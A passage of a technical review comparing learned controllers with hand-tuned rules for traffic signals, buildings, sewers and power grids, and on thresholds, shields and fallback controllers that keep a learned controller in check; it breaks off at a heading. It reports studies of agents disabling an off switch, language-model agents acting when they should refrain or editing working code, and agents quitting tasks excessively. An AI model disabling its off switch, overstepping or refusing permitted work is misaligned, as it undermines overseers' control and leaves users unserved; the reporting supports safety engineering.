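Raising max-pressure's minimum green time from 5 seconds to 15 cut DQN's lead over the rule from 19.4 points to 2.7, a drop of 86 per cent. Each switch takes 5 seconds of yellow and red in all directions, so a signal that switches after every 5 seconds of green wastes half its time. In the realistic version, only 42 per cent of the time remains usable, and the average delay with the 5-second minimum rose from about 1 second to 41.

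DQN still beat the better-tuned rule in both versions, by more than the variation between its five seeds would explain. PPO's lead in the realistic version was only 0.31 points, with a standard deviation of 1.21, so it could be luck. DQN's shorter queues did not always mean that more vehicles got through. When demand was 30 per cent above capacity, DQN let 5,769 vehicles through, compared with 6,070 under fixed-time control.

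Su and Deng then recorded the timing DQN had learned, about 20 seconds for the busier direction and 17.5 for the other, and replayed it as a fixed schedule in SUMO, a simulator that models individual vehicles. Average delay fell to 27.5 seconds, from 135.9 with the 30-second schedule. In that test, training had been useful for tuning a fixed-time signal, and the neural network did not have to run at the junction.

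On a grid of 16 intersections, a shared DQN policy scored −233 per step, against −1,238 for fixed-time control and −1,410 for max-pressure. That comparison omits the best rule Su and Deng tried on the same grid, their own version of max-pressure that switches only when the gain exceeds the time lost. The ranking of PPO and DQN on this grid also reversed when they repeated the training in SUMO, so choosing a learning algorithm for a whole district from one simulator would be rash.

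### Heating and cooling: how much is there to gain?

In *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026) worked out how much any controller could save before judging the learned one. They trained SAC on four tasks in a simulated Brisbane office building. For two tasks, they found a near-optimal result by trying every candidate setting each hour. For the task involving a tank, they planned a whole week with perfect knowledge of weather and demand. The percentages are savings relative to fixed settings or, for the tank task, to having no tank.

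| Task | Best adaptive rule | Learned controller | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool the building before expensive hours | 12.0% | 5.6% | not computed |
| Set the condenser water temperature and number of chillers | 1.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Set the chilled water temperature | −0.05% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Charge and discharge a cold-water tank | 6.3% | 7.8% | 17.4% |

In the second and third tasks, the learned controller did as well as any controller could, but the most it could improve on the best simple option was 1.3 and 0.18 per cent, respectively. Zhao and colleagues put these margins in the same range as their model's error. For the chilled water, the best simple option was to do nothing. Two common rules for adjusting the temperature both used slightly more energy than leaving it alone.

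The tank left far more room for improvement, 11.1 percentage points above the best rule, but the learned controller gained only 1.5 of them. Even that gain depended on the seed, as a second training run saved 4.0 per cent, less than the tuned rule. Part of the bill depended on the week's hour of highest consumption, and SAC did not learn to connect its earlier decisions with that hour. Peak consumption under SAC was 275 kilowatts, barely below the 279 without a tank, while the rule kept it to 209.

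Zhao and colleagues also observed that training went much better when an action of zero meant no intervention than when the controller had to output a target value at every step.

A common alternative to both rules and learning is predictive control, which uses a model to plan several hours ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with two learned controllers, SAC and DDPG, on a simulated house with a heat pump. At the same penalty for discomfort, the learned controllers used 1 to 2 per cent less energy but left the house outside the comfort range about twice as much. Changing the penalty made a far bigger difference, with SAC using 47 per cent more energy at a weight of 100 than at a weight of 2.

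With a weight of 2, SAC, DDPG and predictive control used 2.11 to 2.16 kilowatt-hours per square metre, compared with 2.50 for the house's standard thermostat, which also produced at least four times as much discomfort. With a weight of 100, SAC used more energy than the thermostat, at 3.10. Half of the thermostat's discomfort came in the two hours after the comfort range changed, because it had no advance notice of the change and did not preheat. A timer would have prevented some of this discomfort. Liebeskind and colleagues ran 128 trials to tune each learning algorithm at each weight, and one trial for the thermostat.

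Field results are rarer. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a learned controller and a predictive controller for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. Predictive control saved 18.1 per cent of heating energy compared with a constant temperature setting, and learning saved 20.9 per cent. The confidence intervals, 4.4 to 30.9 and 2.6 to 38.3, overlap almost entirely. The learned controller also kept the house cooler, and the occupants complained three times, so some of its saving came from heating the house less. Its advantage was in labour, since Mulayim and colleagues estimate that fitting out another house would take about six days with learning and nine with predictive control.

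### Sewers and dams: what information does the rule get?

In a combined sewer, rain and wastewater share pipes, and a heavy storm can flood streets or push sewage into a river. Pumps reduce this overflow if they empty the storage tanks in time. In *From Rule-based to Agentic*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated ten real storms on a seven-pump network in eastern China. The existing rule starts a pump when the water in a tank reaches a set level and stops it at a lower one.

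Across the ten storms, the rule let 1.17 million cubic metres overflow or flood. Predictive control reduced this by 85 per cent, but Tian and colleagues gave it complete knowledge of the network and unlimited computing time, which no real operator has. A controller built on a large language model reduced it by 77 per cent. The model had not been trained on this sewer. It received official rain warnings, readings from 13 points in the network and written advice from engineers, and it started the pumps before the rain arrived.

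That is a large improvement, but the rule's only input was the tank level. Tian and colleagues did not test a rule that empties the tanks whenever the weather service issues a warning, so we cannot tell how much of the 77 per cent came from the language model and how much from the warning.

An older stormwater benchmark, *pystorms* (2021), shows how much a better rule can achieve. In its simplest scenario, two basins must keep the flow at the outlet below a limit, and a lower penalty is better. The penalty was 1,630 with no control, 1,624 with a static rule, and 0 with a rule that keeps both basins equally full. A learned controller tested only against the static rule could have looked like a huge improvement, even though a rule that fits in one sentence solves the problem.

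Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Gym4ReaL*, come close to such a comparison. Their PPO controller, which operates a dam to supply water without overflows, beat four simple policies over 13 simulated years. One policy releases random amounts, two release a constant amount and the last follows average past demand. PPO receives the water level and none of the four policies uses it, so PPO's better record on avoiding overflows is unsurprising.

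### Rules written by coding agents

Tuning a rule takes an engineer's time, which has been a reasonable excuse for weak baselines but is becoming less of one. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, asked AI coding agents to write explicit controllers for 13 simulated problems in fluid flow, such as reducing drag. An agent writes a short program, runs it in the simulator, studies the result and revises the program. The agent had the same simulation budget as the learning algorithms and could not use neural networks or hidden data from the simulator.

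The best written rule beat the best learned controller in 8 tasks, tied in 2 and lost in 3. In a turbulent channel, it reduced drag by almost 40 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for the learned controller. The main agent cost about $12 per task. The written rules are programs short enough to check. One of them, for a liquid film flowing downhill, measures the shape of the waves upstream and waits 11 steps before acting, roughly the time a wave needs to reach the actuator.

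These are laboratory flow problems, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment on a power grid or a sewer. Still, a team that can train a controller now also has the resources to make a serious attempt at developing a rule.

### What favours rules and what favours learning

A rule does well when one easily obtained measurement contains most of the information it needs. Processor utilisation tracks the load on a server closely and with little delay, which Zhang and colleagues give as one reason their formula was so hard to beat. The level in a sewer tank is a poorer signal because it rises only after the rain has started. If a rule fails because its signal comes late, it is worth trying an earlier one, such as rainfall, before training a controller.

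Slow changes in load also help a rule, since it can correct an error before it becomes serious. Storage makes a rule that only reacts less effective. The cooling or water stored now determines what is possible tonight, so a controller that doesn't plan will miss savings. Learning could help here, but so could predictive control. Zhao and colleagues point to earlier work on thermal storage in which predictive control did better than learning.

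Margins protect a rule against events it can't foresee, but the operator pays for them all the time. The 30 per cent spare processor capacity in RLScale-Bench was enough for gradual changes but too little for bursts. N-1 security is the same kind of margin on a power grid. Bursts favour a learned controller most clearly when something measurable comes before them. Otherwise both kinds of controller need spare capacity, and the comparison should give them spare capacity of equal cost.

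A rule is never fitted to a training set, which is an advantage when conditions change, but its numbers may still suit only the old conditions. One of the programs in Garnier and colleagues' experiments did badly when they moved it to a faster flow, and worked again after the agent revised it. Learned controllers can lose their advantage over rules even when they train under the new conditions. In *Active Inference for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control in Noisy Nonstationary IoT Environments*, Toth, Ambroladze and colleagues (2026) trained a separate DQN for each of four traffic scenarios and ran 100 seeds of each. With perfect sensors, vehicles waited about half as long under DQN as under a simple rule (7,132 seconds against 14,172). With hidden vehicles, bad weather and an accident, the waits were nearly equal (71,741 seconds against 72,247).

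A third controller did best in those conditions, with 56,977 seconds. It estimates how congested each road probably is and uses partly hand-written tables to predict the effect of a green or red light. Individual runs varied widely, but the gap between the averages over 100 seeds is unlikely to be chance. Noisy sensors are therefore a reason to test a controller that tracks its uncertainty, whether or not it is learned.

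Tuning can matter more than all of these factors, as it did with the minimum green time for max-pressure. Two easy checks guard against this. The first, done before training, is to estimate the best achievable result, as Zhao and colleagues did with a search that took minutes. If that result beats a good rule by less than the simulator's error, a learned controller isn't justified. The second, done after training, is to run the rule across the full range of its one or two settings and plot cost against violations. The learned controller is worth considering only if it falls clearly on the better side of that curve.

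## Decide when the controller may act at all

A controller that beats the best rule on average can still send a harmful command when none is needed. Its designers can prevent many such commands by deciding in advance when it may act and having it leave the equipment alone otherwise. This only works if the equipment can be left alone, which depends on the system and sometimes on the time of day.

### What happens if nobody touches it

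Suppose a measurement is a distance x from its intended value, the equipment tolerates a distance of at most L, and nobody sends a new command.

In a system that settles, x stops growing by itself. For example, a room with constant heating loses heat faster as it warms up, so its temperature levels off. Doing nothing is safe if the temperature levels off within the limits.

In a system that drifts, x grows at a roughly constant rate v and reaches the limit L after (L − x) / v. A sewer tank in steady rain and a power line during the morning rise in demand both behave this way. A line at ρ = 0.85 that gains 0.01 every five minutes reaches its limit in 75 minutes. Engineers can therefore calculate how long the controller can safely do nothing.

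In an unstable system, the deviation x grows at a rate proportional to its size. If it doubles every T seconds, the time left before it reaches the limit L is T × log₂(L / x). With a doubling time of ten seconds and a deviation that starts at 1 per cent of the limit, about 66 seconds remain. Noticing the deviation when it is half as large gains only ten seconds, whereas noticing the drifting line at 0.80 instead of 0.85 would gain 25 minutes.

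A power grid can behave in all of these ways. It may be steady at night and drift in the morning, and it was unstable in the last half-minute of the 2024 Balkan blackout. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues, 2020), a simulated 14-substation grid left alone survived 297 of 1,000 different weeks. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025), a similar grid left alone survived 18 per cent of the time steps in normal operation and 4.3 per cent when an opponent disconnected lines. So these grids can usually run for a while without control, but for much less time after a fault.

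Engineers should therefore run this test from the conditions where the controller is likely to stop, including layouts it has created. A grid that survives six days from an orderly layout may last only an hour if the controller stops partway through rearranging it.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

Fail-safe equipment moves to a safe state by itself when its control fails. On many trains, compressed air holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. Fail-operational equipment keeps working after a failure, usually by using a second controller. Airliners carry several flight computers for this reason.

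A system that settles within its limits can easily be made fail-safe. An unstable system has to be fail-operational, because it has no state in which it can wait. For a drifting system, the choice depends on whether help arrives before the system reaches its limit.

Stopping has consequences even where a safe state exists. A stopped train blocks the trains behind it, and stopping in a tunnel during a fire can endanger passengers. Machines also respond differently when commands stop. Some valves stay in position when the signal disappears, while others spring shut. A pump that keeps following its last command may empty its tank and run dry if it was on, or let the tank overflow if it was off. Designers need to know what each device does when commands stop, and test that behaviour as they would test the response to any command.

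### Doing nothing since when?

The phrase "doing nothing" is also ambiguous in time. Researchers in AI safety ran into this problem when they tried to train agents to avoid side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, changed the agent's reward at each step to

r − β × d

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the current state is from a baseline state, and β sets how much that distance matters. The agent's behaviour turned out to depend heavily on the baseline.

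The first baseline was the agent's starting state. In one toy environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change, so agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt, even though nobody had asked them to protect it.

Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Agents with this baseline left the sushi alone, but some failed in an environment where a vase was about to fall off the belt. They rescued the vase to earn their reward, then put it back on the belt because it would have broken if they had never acted.

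Krakovna and colleagues got better results by comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This "stepwise" baseline avoided both failures when combined with a distance measure that reflects how many other states the agent has made unreachable.

Grid controllers need two comparisons with doing nothing. The benchmarks compare the controller with doing nothing from the start of the scenario, while a check before each command compares that command with doing nothing from that point on. Once a controller has split several substations, the two comparisons start from different layouts. The check helps to choose the next command, but a controller could pass it every time and still lead the grid, through a series of reasonable steps, into a layout that cannot be left alone, which only the comparison from the start would reveal.

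Measuring from the previous step also misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. Krakovna and colleagues handle this by simulating both versions of the world forward without further actions and comparing the results. A grid controller can do the same by simulating the next hour with and without the proposed command, taking no further action in either case. But a control room lacks the perfect model of its grid that they had of their toy worlds.

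They also describe a case in which inaction is a useless standard. A car on a winding road crashes if the driver does nothing, so almost any behaviour is better by comparison, even spilling coffee in the car. They suggest a more sensible default, such as following the road. For an unstable plant, the equivalent is to compare each command with what a fallback controller would do.

In an environment with an off switch that would end the run early, some agents disabled the switch. With the never-acted baseline, agents did this when the penalty counted only lost options, but not when it counted every change. A penalty meant to make a controller cautious can therefore affect whether it disables its off switch, so the stop function should not depend on the trained part.

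### How an activation threshold works

In a system that tolerates inaction for a while, the usual safeguard is an activation threshold, the level of stress below which the learned controller may not act. For a grid, one decision goes like this:

1. The program finds the highest line loading on the grid. If it is below the threshold, the program chooses the do-nothing action without consulting the learned controller.
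2. If it is above the threshold, the learned controller proposes one or more actions.
3. A simulator predicts the highest loading after each proposal and after doing nothing.
4. The program sends the best proposal only if it beats doing nothing. If nothing does, and the forecast without action is dangerous, the fallback controller takes over.

Subramanian et al. and de Mol et al. both set the threshold at 0.95. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) describes a rule-based controller that, above the threshold, applies an N-1 check like the one Lehna et al. use. If no action passes, the controller falls back to an ordinary greedy choice.

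The threshold also makes training easier. Subramanian and colleagues call it simple but crucial, because the agent no longer has to learn what to do on a lightly loaded grid. De Mol and colleagues add up the rewards that accrue while the agent is idle and credit them to its last action. An action that keeps the grid below the threshold for six hours therefore receives far more reward than one that needs correcting after ten minutes.

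With this threshold and training on a single difficult week, Subramanian and colleagues' agent got the grid through 965 of the 1,000 weeks at least once, with between 14 and 40 tries at each week. Allowing many tries is a reasonable test for a program that suggests options to an operator, who can discard the bad ones. It doesn't show how many weeks the agent would survive on one try, which is what matters if it sends commands itself.

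### Separate levels for acting and for going back

A controller that splits a substation to reduce the loading on a line should eventually restore the original layout. If it uses the same loading threshold for both decisions, it may keep switching between the two layouts. The split brings the loading below the threshold, so the controller restores the original layout. The loading then rises above the threshold, and the controller splits the substation again.

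The remedy is a gap between the two levels, in which the controller leaves things as they are. Household thermostats also have such a gap. L2RPN Baselines' *OptimCVXPY*, the documentation for the optimiser mentioned earlier, gives preventing this oscillation as the main reason for the optimiser's intermediate state.

In the following made-up morning, splitting one substation lowers the peak loading by 0.10, and each command takes effect by the next measurement. Two controllers both split the substation when the peak loading is above 0.90. The first restores it when the loading is below 0.90. The second restores it only if the loading is below 0.80 and the simulator predicts that it will stay below 0.80 after the restoration.

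| Time | Peak loading, original layout | Peak loading, split layout | Controller with one level | Controller with two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:05 | 0.88 | 0.78 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 08:10 | 0.92 | 0.82 | Split | Split |
| 08:15 | 0.93 | 0.83 | Restore | Nothing |
| 08:20 | 0.94 | 0.84 | Split | Nothing |
| 08:25 | 0.93 | 0.83 | Restore | Nothing |
| 08:30 | 0.92 | 0.82 | Split | Nothing |
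| 08:35 | 0.91 | 0.81 | Restore | Nothing |
| 08:40 | 0.88 | 0.78 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 08:45 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Nothing | Restore |
| 08:50 | 0.79 | 0.69 | Nothing | Nothing |

At 08:10, the simulator predicts a peak of 0.93 for the next step if the controller does nothing. Suppose the learned controller first proposes a switch at another substation, with a predicted peak of 0.96, and the program rejects it. The controller then proposes the split, with a predicted peak of 0.83, and the program sends it. At 08:40 the loading is down to 0.78, but restoring the substation would bring it to 0.85, so the program waits. Five minutes later that forecast has fallen to 0.79, and the program restores the original layout.

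The two-level controller switches twice, while the single-level controller switches six times and leaves the line's loading above 0.90 at three measurements instead of one. The benchmarks impose a 15-minute wait between switches, which would slow the repeated switching but not prevent it. After restoring the substation at 08:25, the single-level controller would have to wait until 08:40 to split it again, even though the loading was back at 0.92.

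The simulated check matters as much as the gap. If the split had lowered a line's loading by 0.15, restoring the layout would raise it from 0.79 to 0.94, enough to cross a gap of 0.10. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) restores the layout only if the peak stays below 0.80 afterwards. De Mol and colleagues accept a predicted peak of 0.90 but restore only between three and six in the morning, when demand is low.

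### What forced idling achieved in RL2Grid

*RL2Grid* measures the value of idling most clearly, because it trained three standard algorithms with and without it. In the plain version, the agent chose an action at every step. In the idle version, a rule forced it to do nothing while every line was below 95 per cent of its limit. The restoring version used those periods to return the grid to its original layout, one substation at a time. All the agents in the table below chose from 50 switching actions, and a score of 1 means the grid ran for a full month.

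| Grid | Algorithm | Plain | Idle | Restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | DQN | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| | PPO | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| | SAC | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 36 substations, with opponent | DQN | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| | PPO | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| | SAC | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 118 substations | DQN | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| | PPO | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| | SAC | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
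| 118 substations, with opponent and batteries | DQN | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| | PPO | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| | SAC | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Forced idling helped every algorithm on every grid. On the small grid, DQN had failed within about two days, but with forced idling it ran for most of the month. The versions with rules did better even though they got through considerably fewer training steps in the 48 hours allowed for every run.

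On the larger grids, idling raised the scores but did not make the controllers usable. The best score there was 0.29, or a little over eight days. Agents that adjusted generators instead of switching, and had neither rule, scored at most 0.25.

In *RL2Grid*, restoring the layout did better than idling in all nine comparisons on the larger grids, while idling did better on the small grid. The paper's text nevertheless concludes that idling works better. Two of the nine differences are only 0.01 and could be chance, while the largest is 0.12. The results on the larger grids agree with Lehna and colleagues' finding that returning to the original topology helps. The small grid may be an exception because the restoring version acts above 95 per cent and restores below 95 per cent. With no gap between those levels, it may have been undoing useful changes.

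The table has no baseline that does nothing throughout, so readers can't tell whether a score of 0.18 on 118 substations is better than leaving the grid alone. A rule that forces the agent to idle most of the time brings it closer to that baseline, so part of the improvement may come from the agent doing less damage.

*RL2Grid* also tested a version of PPO that was trained to be cautious through penalties for overloads or for cutting off customers. Even on the small grid, it performed poorly, still broke the limits, and had worse overloads than the agents trained without penalties. For these algorithms, a hand-written rule outside the neural network worked much better than a penalty during training.

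### How much better than nothing an action must be

The check in step 4 above compares two predictions, and either may be wrong. A sensible rule therefore requires a margin:

act only if C(nothing) − C(action) > k × σ

C is the expected cost over a chosen period, including the cost of the action itself. σ is the typical error in the predicted difference, and k expresses how cautious the operator wants to be.

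Suppose losing a certain line would cost 100 units. The simulator estimates a 4 per cent chance of losing it in the next hour if the controller does nothing, and a 1 per cent chance if it makes a switch that costs 0.5 units. The expected costs are 4 and 1.5 units, so the switch saves 2.5. Suppose also that past predictions of such savings were typically off by 1.5. A controller that acts only when the predicted saving exceeds k times the typical error would then act if k = 1 and wait if k = 2.

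Both predictions should use the same forecast of demand and weather, so that errors in the forecast partly cancel and leave mainly the error in the action's predicted effect. Engineers can estimate this remaining error by comparing earlier predictions with what happened after real commands. The score used to compare the predictions should also include more than peak loading, since a drop from 1.03 to 0.99 matters far more than a drop from 0.83 to 0.79.

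The margin favours inaction, which is justified only where people know more about the consequences of inaction than about those of the action. This is often true of a steady grid in its usual layout, but it is false for an unstable system and may be false for a grid that has just lost two lines. In such cases, the comparison should favour a tested emergency action.

Safe policy improvement, a branch of reinforcement learning, formalises the same caution. It starts from the logs of a policy already in use and looks for a new one that, with high probability, won't do noticeably worse. One method, baseline bootstrapping, counts how often the logs contain each action in each situation. The new policy copies the old one where the count is too low and may choose whatever looks best in the data elsewhere.

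On a real grid, this would change very little at first. Operators use only a few of the tens of thousands of possible switching actions, so the logs contain no trials of the rest. A simulator can supply millions of trials, but a guarantee based on them holds for the real grid only as far as the simulator matches it. The old policy may also involve acting. If operators reroute power every morning, the cautious default is to keep rerouting it.

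### Does a threshold make the controller act too late?

One objection to a threshold is that it forbids the easiest kind of prevention. The three parallel lines described earlier, each at ρ = 0.7, are not N-1 secure, but they would not trigger a threshold of 0.95. Before the Balkan blackout, the grid spent twelve minutes in a state where one more failure could bring it down. A controller that checked only current loadings might have stayed idle throughout.

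For slow changes, the threshold can allow for the time a remedy takes. If loading can rise by 0.02 per step and the remedy needs four switches, one per step, the controller has to start when loading reaches 0.92 at the latest. This calculation doesn't help against the sudden loss of a line, so the trigger for that case has to be the loading that the simulator predicts after the worst single failure, even though computing it takes many more simulations.

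*HUGO* (2024) describes a compromise with several levels. When the peak is above 0.95, the trained agent chooses an emergency action. Between 0.85 and 0.95, the program searches a list of target layouts for one that would bring the peak below 0.85, then makes the necessary switches one at a time. Between 0.80 and 0.85 it does nothing, and below 0.80 it considers restoring the original layout. Prevention starts earlier, but only with layouts that the designers selected beforehand.

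Lowering the threshold for every action makes the controller act more often, and each action is another chance for an error in the model to do harm. Switching may also wear out the equipment, and *RL2Grid* notes that engineers disagree about how often switching is safe. It seems reasonable to set a low threshold for minor, reversible actions and a high one for actions with serious consequences, such as disconnecting customers.

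Designers can rule out some risky actions without setting a threshold. De Mol and colleagues removed every action that would leave a busbar connected by only one line, because losing that line could immediately cut off customers. This reduced the number of available actions on the 14-substation grid from 178 to 73. A stricter approach lets the learned controller act only inside a region from which a fallback controller can provably keep the system safe.

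### Do language-model agents refrain when they should?

Language models can also run equipment through software tools, as in the sewer experiment described earlier. They have no single number like ρ to set a threshold on, so their developers often rely on the model to detect when it should not act. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models do this unreliably.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of office and computing tasks. In one version of each task, the agent should act. The other version contains a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting records, that makes acting wrong. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models got both versions right in 59.5 per cent of the pairs. On average, models succeeded in 81 per cent of the tasks where they should act and 59 per cent of those where they should refrain.

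In 74 per cent of the failures where the problem appeared during the task, the agent had seen it and went ahead anyway. Models were no more careful when an action would change something than when the task was only to write a report. Liu and colleagues found no steady progress, although newer models may well do better. Recent Claude and Gemini models had become better at refraining, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families had become better at acting and worse at refraining.

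Coding agents show the same bias. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) sent agents reports of 200 bugs that had already been fixed. The agents changed the working code in 35 to 65 per cent of cases. Telling them to reproduce the bug first did not help, but explicitly allowing them to leave the code alone raised the share of correct refusals from 65 to 80.5 per cent for one model and from 60.5 to 88.5 per cent for another. When the bug was only partly fixed, however, the same instruction made these models more likely to leave broken code unchanged. The rate rose from 71 to 81 per cent for one and from 77 to 94 per cent for the other.

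Instructions to resist criticism have a similar drawback. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that standard agents made unnecessary edits after 56 to 80 per cent of mistaken complaints, but that rules telling one model to stand firm made it ignore more than half of the valid bug reports. Recording claims about the code before the complaint arrived worked better, reducing the rate of unnecessary edits to between 23 and 50 per cent. A grid controller could likewise log its forecast before an operator questions a command, so that both can check the disagreement against a fixed record.

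Letting an agent quit helps more if its instructions say when to quit. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 risky tasks with simulated tools, including bank accounts and traffic control. Merely telling the models that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Listing the conditions under which they must quit raised it by 0.40, with almost no average loss of helpfulness. However, the safety score rewards quitting by design, because an agent that takes no risky action gets full marks. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 per cent of the tasks, while one small Llama model never quit. *Just Do It!?* (2025) found that prompts had only a limited effect on nine models that controlled a computer, and that smaller models looked safer mainly because they were less able to finish harmful tasks.

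Quitting is fine for a bank transfer, but on a grid with a rising load it would leave nobody in charge. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a more useful kind of pause. A safeguard outside the model blocks the next command if a required input is missing, if nobody has confirmed the state of the system, or if the agent lacks permission. It then requests the missing input, makes one limited check or hands the task to a person. In the paper's preliminary tests, such safeguards blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions and let 75 to 92 per cent of authorised tasks proceed. That block rate is too low for infrastructure to rely on them alone.

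They also point out that common benchmarks measure restraint badly. On τ-bench, an agent that returns an empty response scores 38 per cent, more than the language model GPT-4o, a flaw that a do-nothing baseline would have revealed.

The paired tasks would be easy to adapt for a grid. Engineers could take a situation in which the controller should act and change one fact so that the same command becomes harmful. For example, a line could be out for maintenance, or a sensor could have stopped updating. A controller that sends the command in both versions has not learned when to act, even if its survival rate is high.

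## Build the fallback controller and the switch to it

Once the learned controller is active, an activation threshold no longer protects against its mistakes, and an unstable system cannot be left without control. Designers therefore need a second controller that can take over and a rule that switches to it while it can still succeed.

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. A high-performance controller, here the learned one, runs the system most of the time. The fallback controller may be slower or more wasteful, but it is simple enough to analyse mathematically. A monitor checks the system at short intervals and selects which controller to use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller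 can be as complicated as its designers like, because the safety argument depends on the fallback and the monitor.

The fallback controller should work by a different method from the learned one, because a second copy of the learned controller would make the same mistake in the same situation. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, gives this reason for pairing different types of controller.

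### Where the fallback can still recover

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, work out the switching rule for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. They start with the region of attraction, the set of all states from which the fallback brings the robot back to the path. They then remove the states from which the robot would leave the pavement on its way back, which leaves the recoverable region. The learned controller may stay in charge only if the robot would still be inside that region after the worst the controller could do before the fallback takes effect.

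A system with a single variable shows what this demands. Let x be the deviation from the intended value, and let it change according to

dx/dt = 0.5x + u

where u is the command, which the equipment limits to between −1 and 1. The term 0.5x makes the system unstable. The best the fallback can do against a positive deviation is u = −1, and this reduces x only if 0.5x is less than 1. The fallback can therefore recover only from |x| below 2.

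Now suppose the fallback takes effect d seconds after the monitor's last check, and in the meantime the learned controller sends the worst possible command, u = 1. The deviation grows from x₀ to (x₀ + 2)e^(0.5d) − 2. For this to stay below 2, the starting point has to satisfy

x₀ < 4e^(−0.5d) − 2

| Delay | Switch by x = | Share of the recoverable region left to the learned controller |
|---|---|---|
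| 0.1 s | 1.805 | 90% |
| 0.5 s | 1.115 | 56% |
| 1 s | 0.426 | 21% |
| 1.39 s | 0 | none |

The delay has to include all the time before the equipment responds: the interval between checks, the computation time, and the time a valve or switch needs to move. If the total were 1.39 seconds, the learned controller could never run.

Doing nothing (u = 0) can't serve as the fallback here, because the deviation would grow from 1 to 2 in 1.39 seconds, and after that even the strongest command couldn't bring it back.

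If the monitor receives each command before it takes effect, and the command then stays fixed until the next check, the monitor can test that command instead of allowing for the worst possible one. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, u = 0 would be acceptable up to x = 1.56. Jäger and colleagues use this version, which restricts the learned controller less.

Switching near the edge of the recoverable region is risky even when the calculation allows it. The fallback needs 1.39 seconds to bring the deviation to zero from x = 1, but six seconds from x = 1.9, and a small disturbance in that time could push the system out of the region. If disturbances can add up to 0.1 to the rate of change, the region's limit drops to 1.8, and the switching level for a half-second delay drops from 1.115 to 0.915.

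No such formula exists for a power grid. The recoverable region is the set of conditions from which the fallback can relieve every overloaded line before its relay opens, and it depends on the grid's layout, demand and relay settings. Engineers would have to estimate it by starting the fallback from many simulated conditions. Zheng and colleagues caution that a threshold calibrated this way is empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee. Some of the region's limits are obvious without simulation. A fallback that acts every five minutes could not count on recovering from an overload on the Sarajevo line, whose relay has a 20-second delay. It would have to take over before the overload or run much faster.

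### Switch, shield or filter

A system can also stop a bad command without handing over control completely. A shield replaces only that command, and then the learned controller continues. A safety filter changes the command only as much as needed to keep the predicted state within a limit.

Suppose the system above is at x = 1.3 and the learned controller proposes u = 1 for the next half second:

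| Design | Command sent | x after half a second |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1 | 2.24 |
| Filter with a limit of 1.8 | 0.23 | 1.80 |
| Shield that substitutes "do nothing" | 0 | 1.67 |
| Full switching to the fallback | −1 | 1.10 |

The filter interferes least and leaves the system closest to the limit. From 1.80, it has to override almost every command, because only those of −0.90 or lower keep the deviation within the limit. The shield's result looks better, but if the shield substitutes "do nothing" again at the next step, x reaches 2.14 and the system cannot be recovered. A shield must check the substitute as carefully as the proposed command, and its list must include a strong corrective command.

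*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) compares the guarantees and computing needs of these designs. A filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every control period. For some systems, nobody can guarantee that the solver finishes in time, and conflicting limits may leave it without a solution. Near the edge, the limits can also switch on and off repeatedly, which makes the commands jump and wears out the equipment. Full switching reduces performance more but needs little computation while the system runs.

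They also consider blending, which sends a weighted average of both controllers' commands and shifts the weight towards the fallback as danger grows. This avoids sudden jumps, but opposite commands can cancel out. In the example, an equal mix of 1 and −1 gives 0, which is the do-nothing action.

A shield is the natural choice for topology actions because a switching operation cannot be partly carried out. Filters suit continuous settings such as generator output or water temperature. The designs also combine well. Zheng and colleagues suggest restricting individual commands when a problem is local, and switching completely to the fallback controller when the assumptions behind the learned controller no longer hold, for instance because its uncertainty is too large.

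### A shield for grid agents

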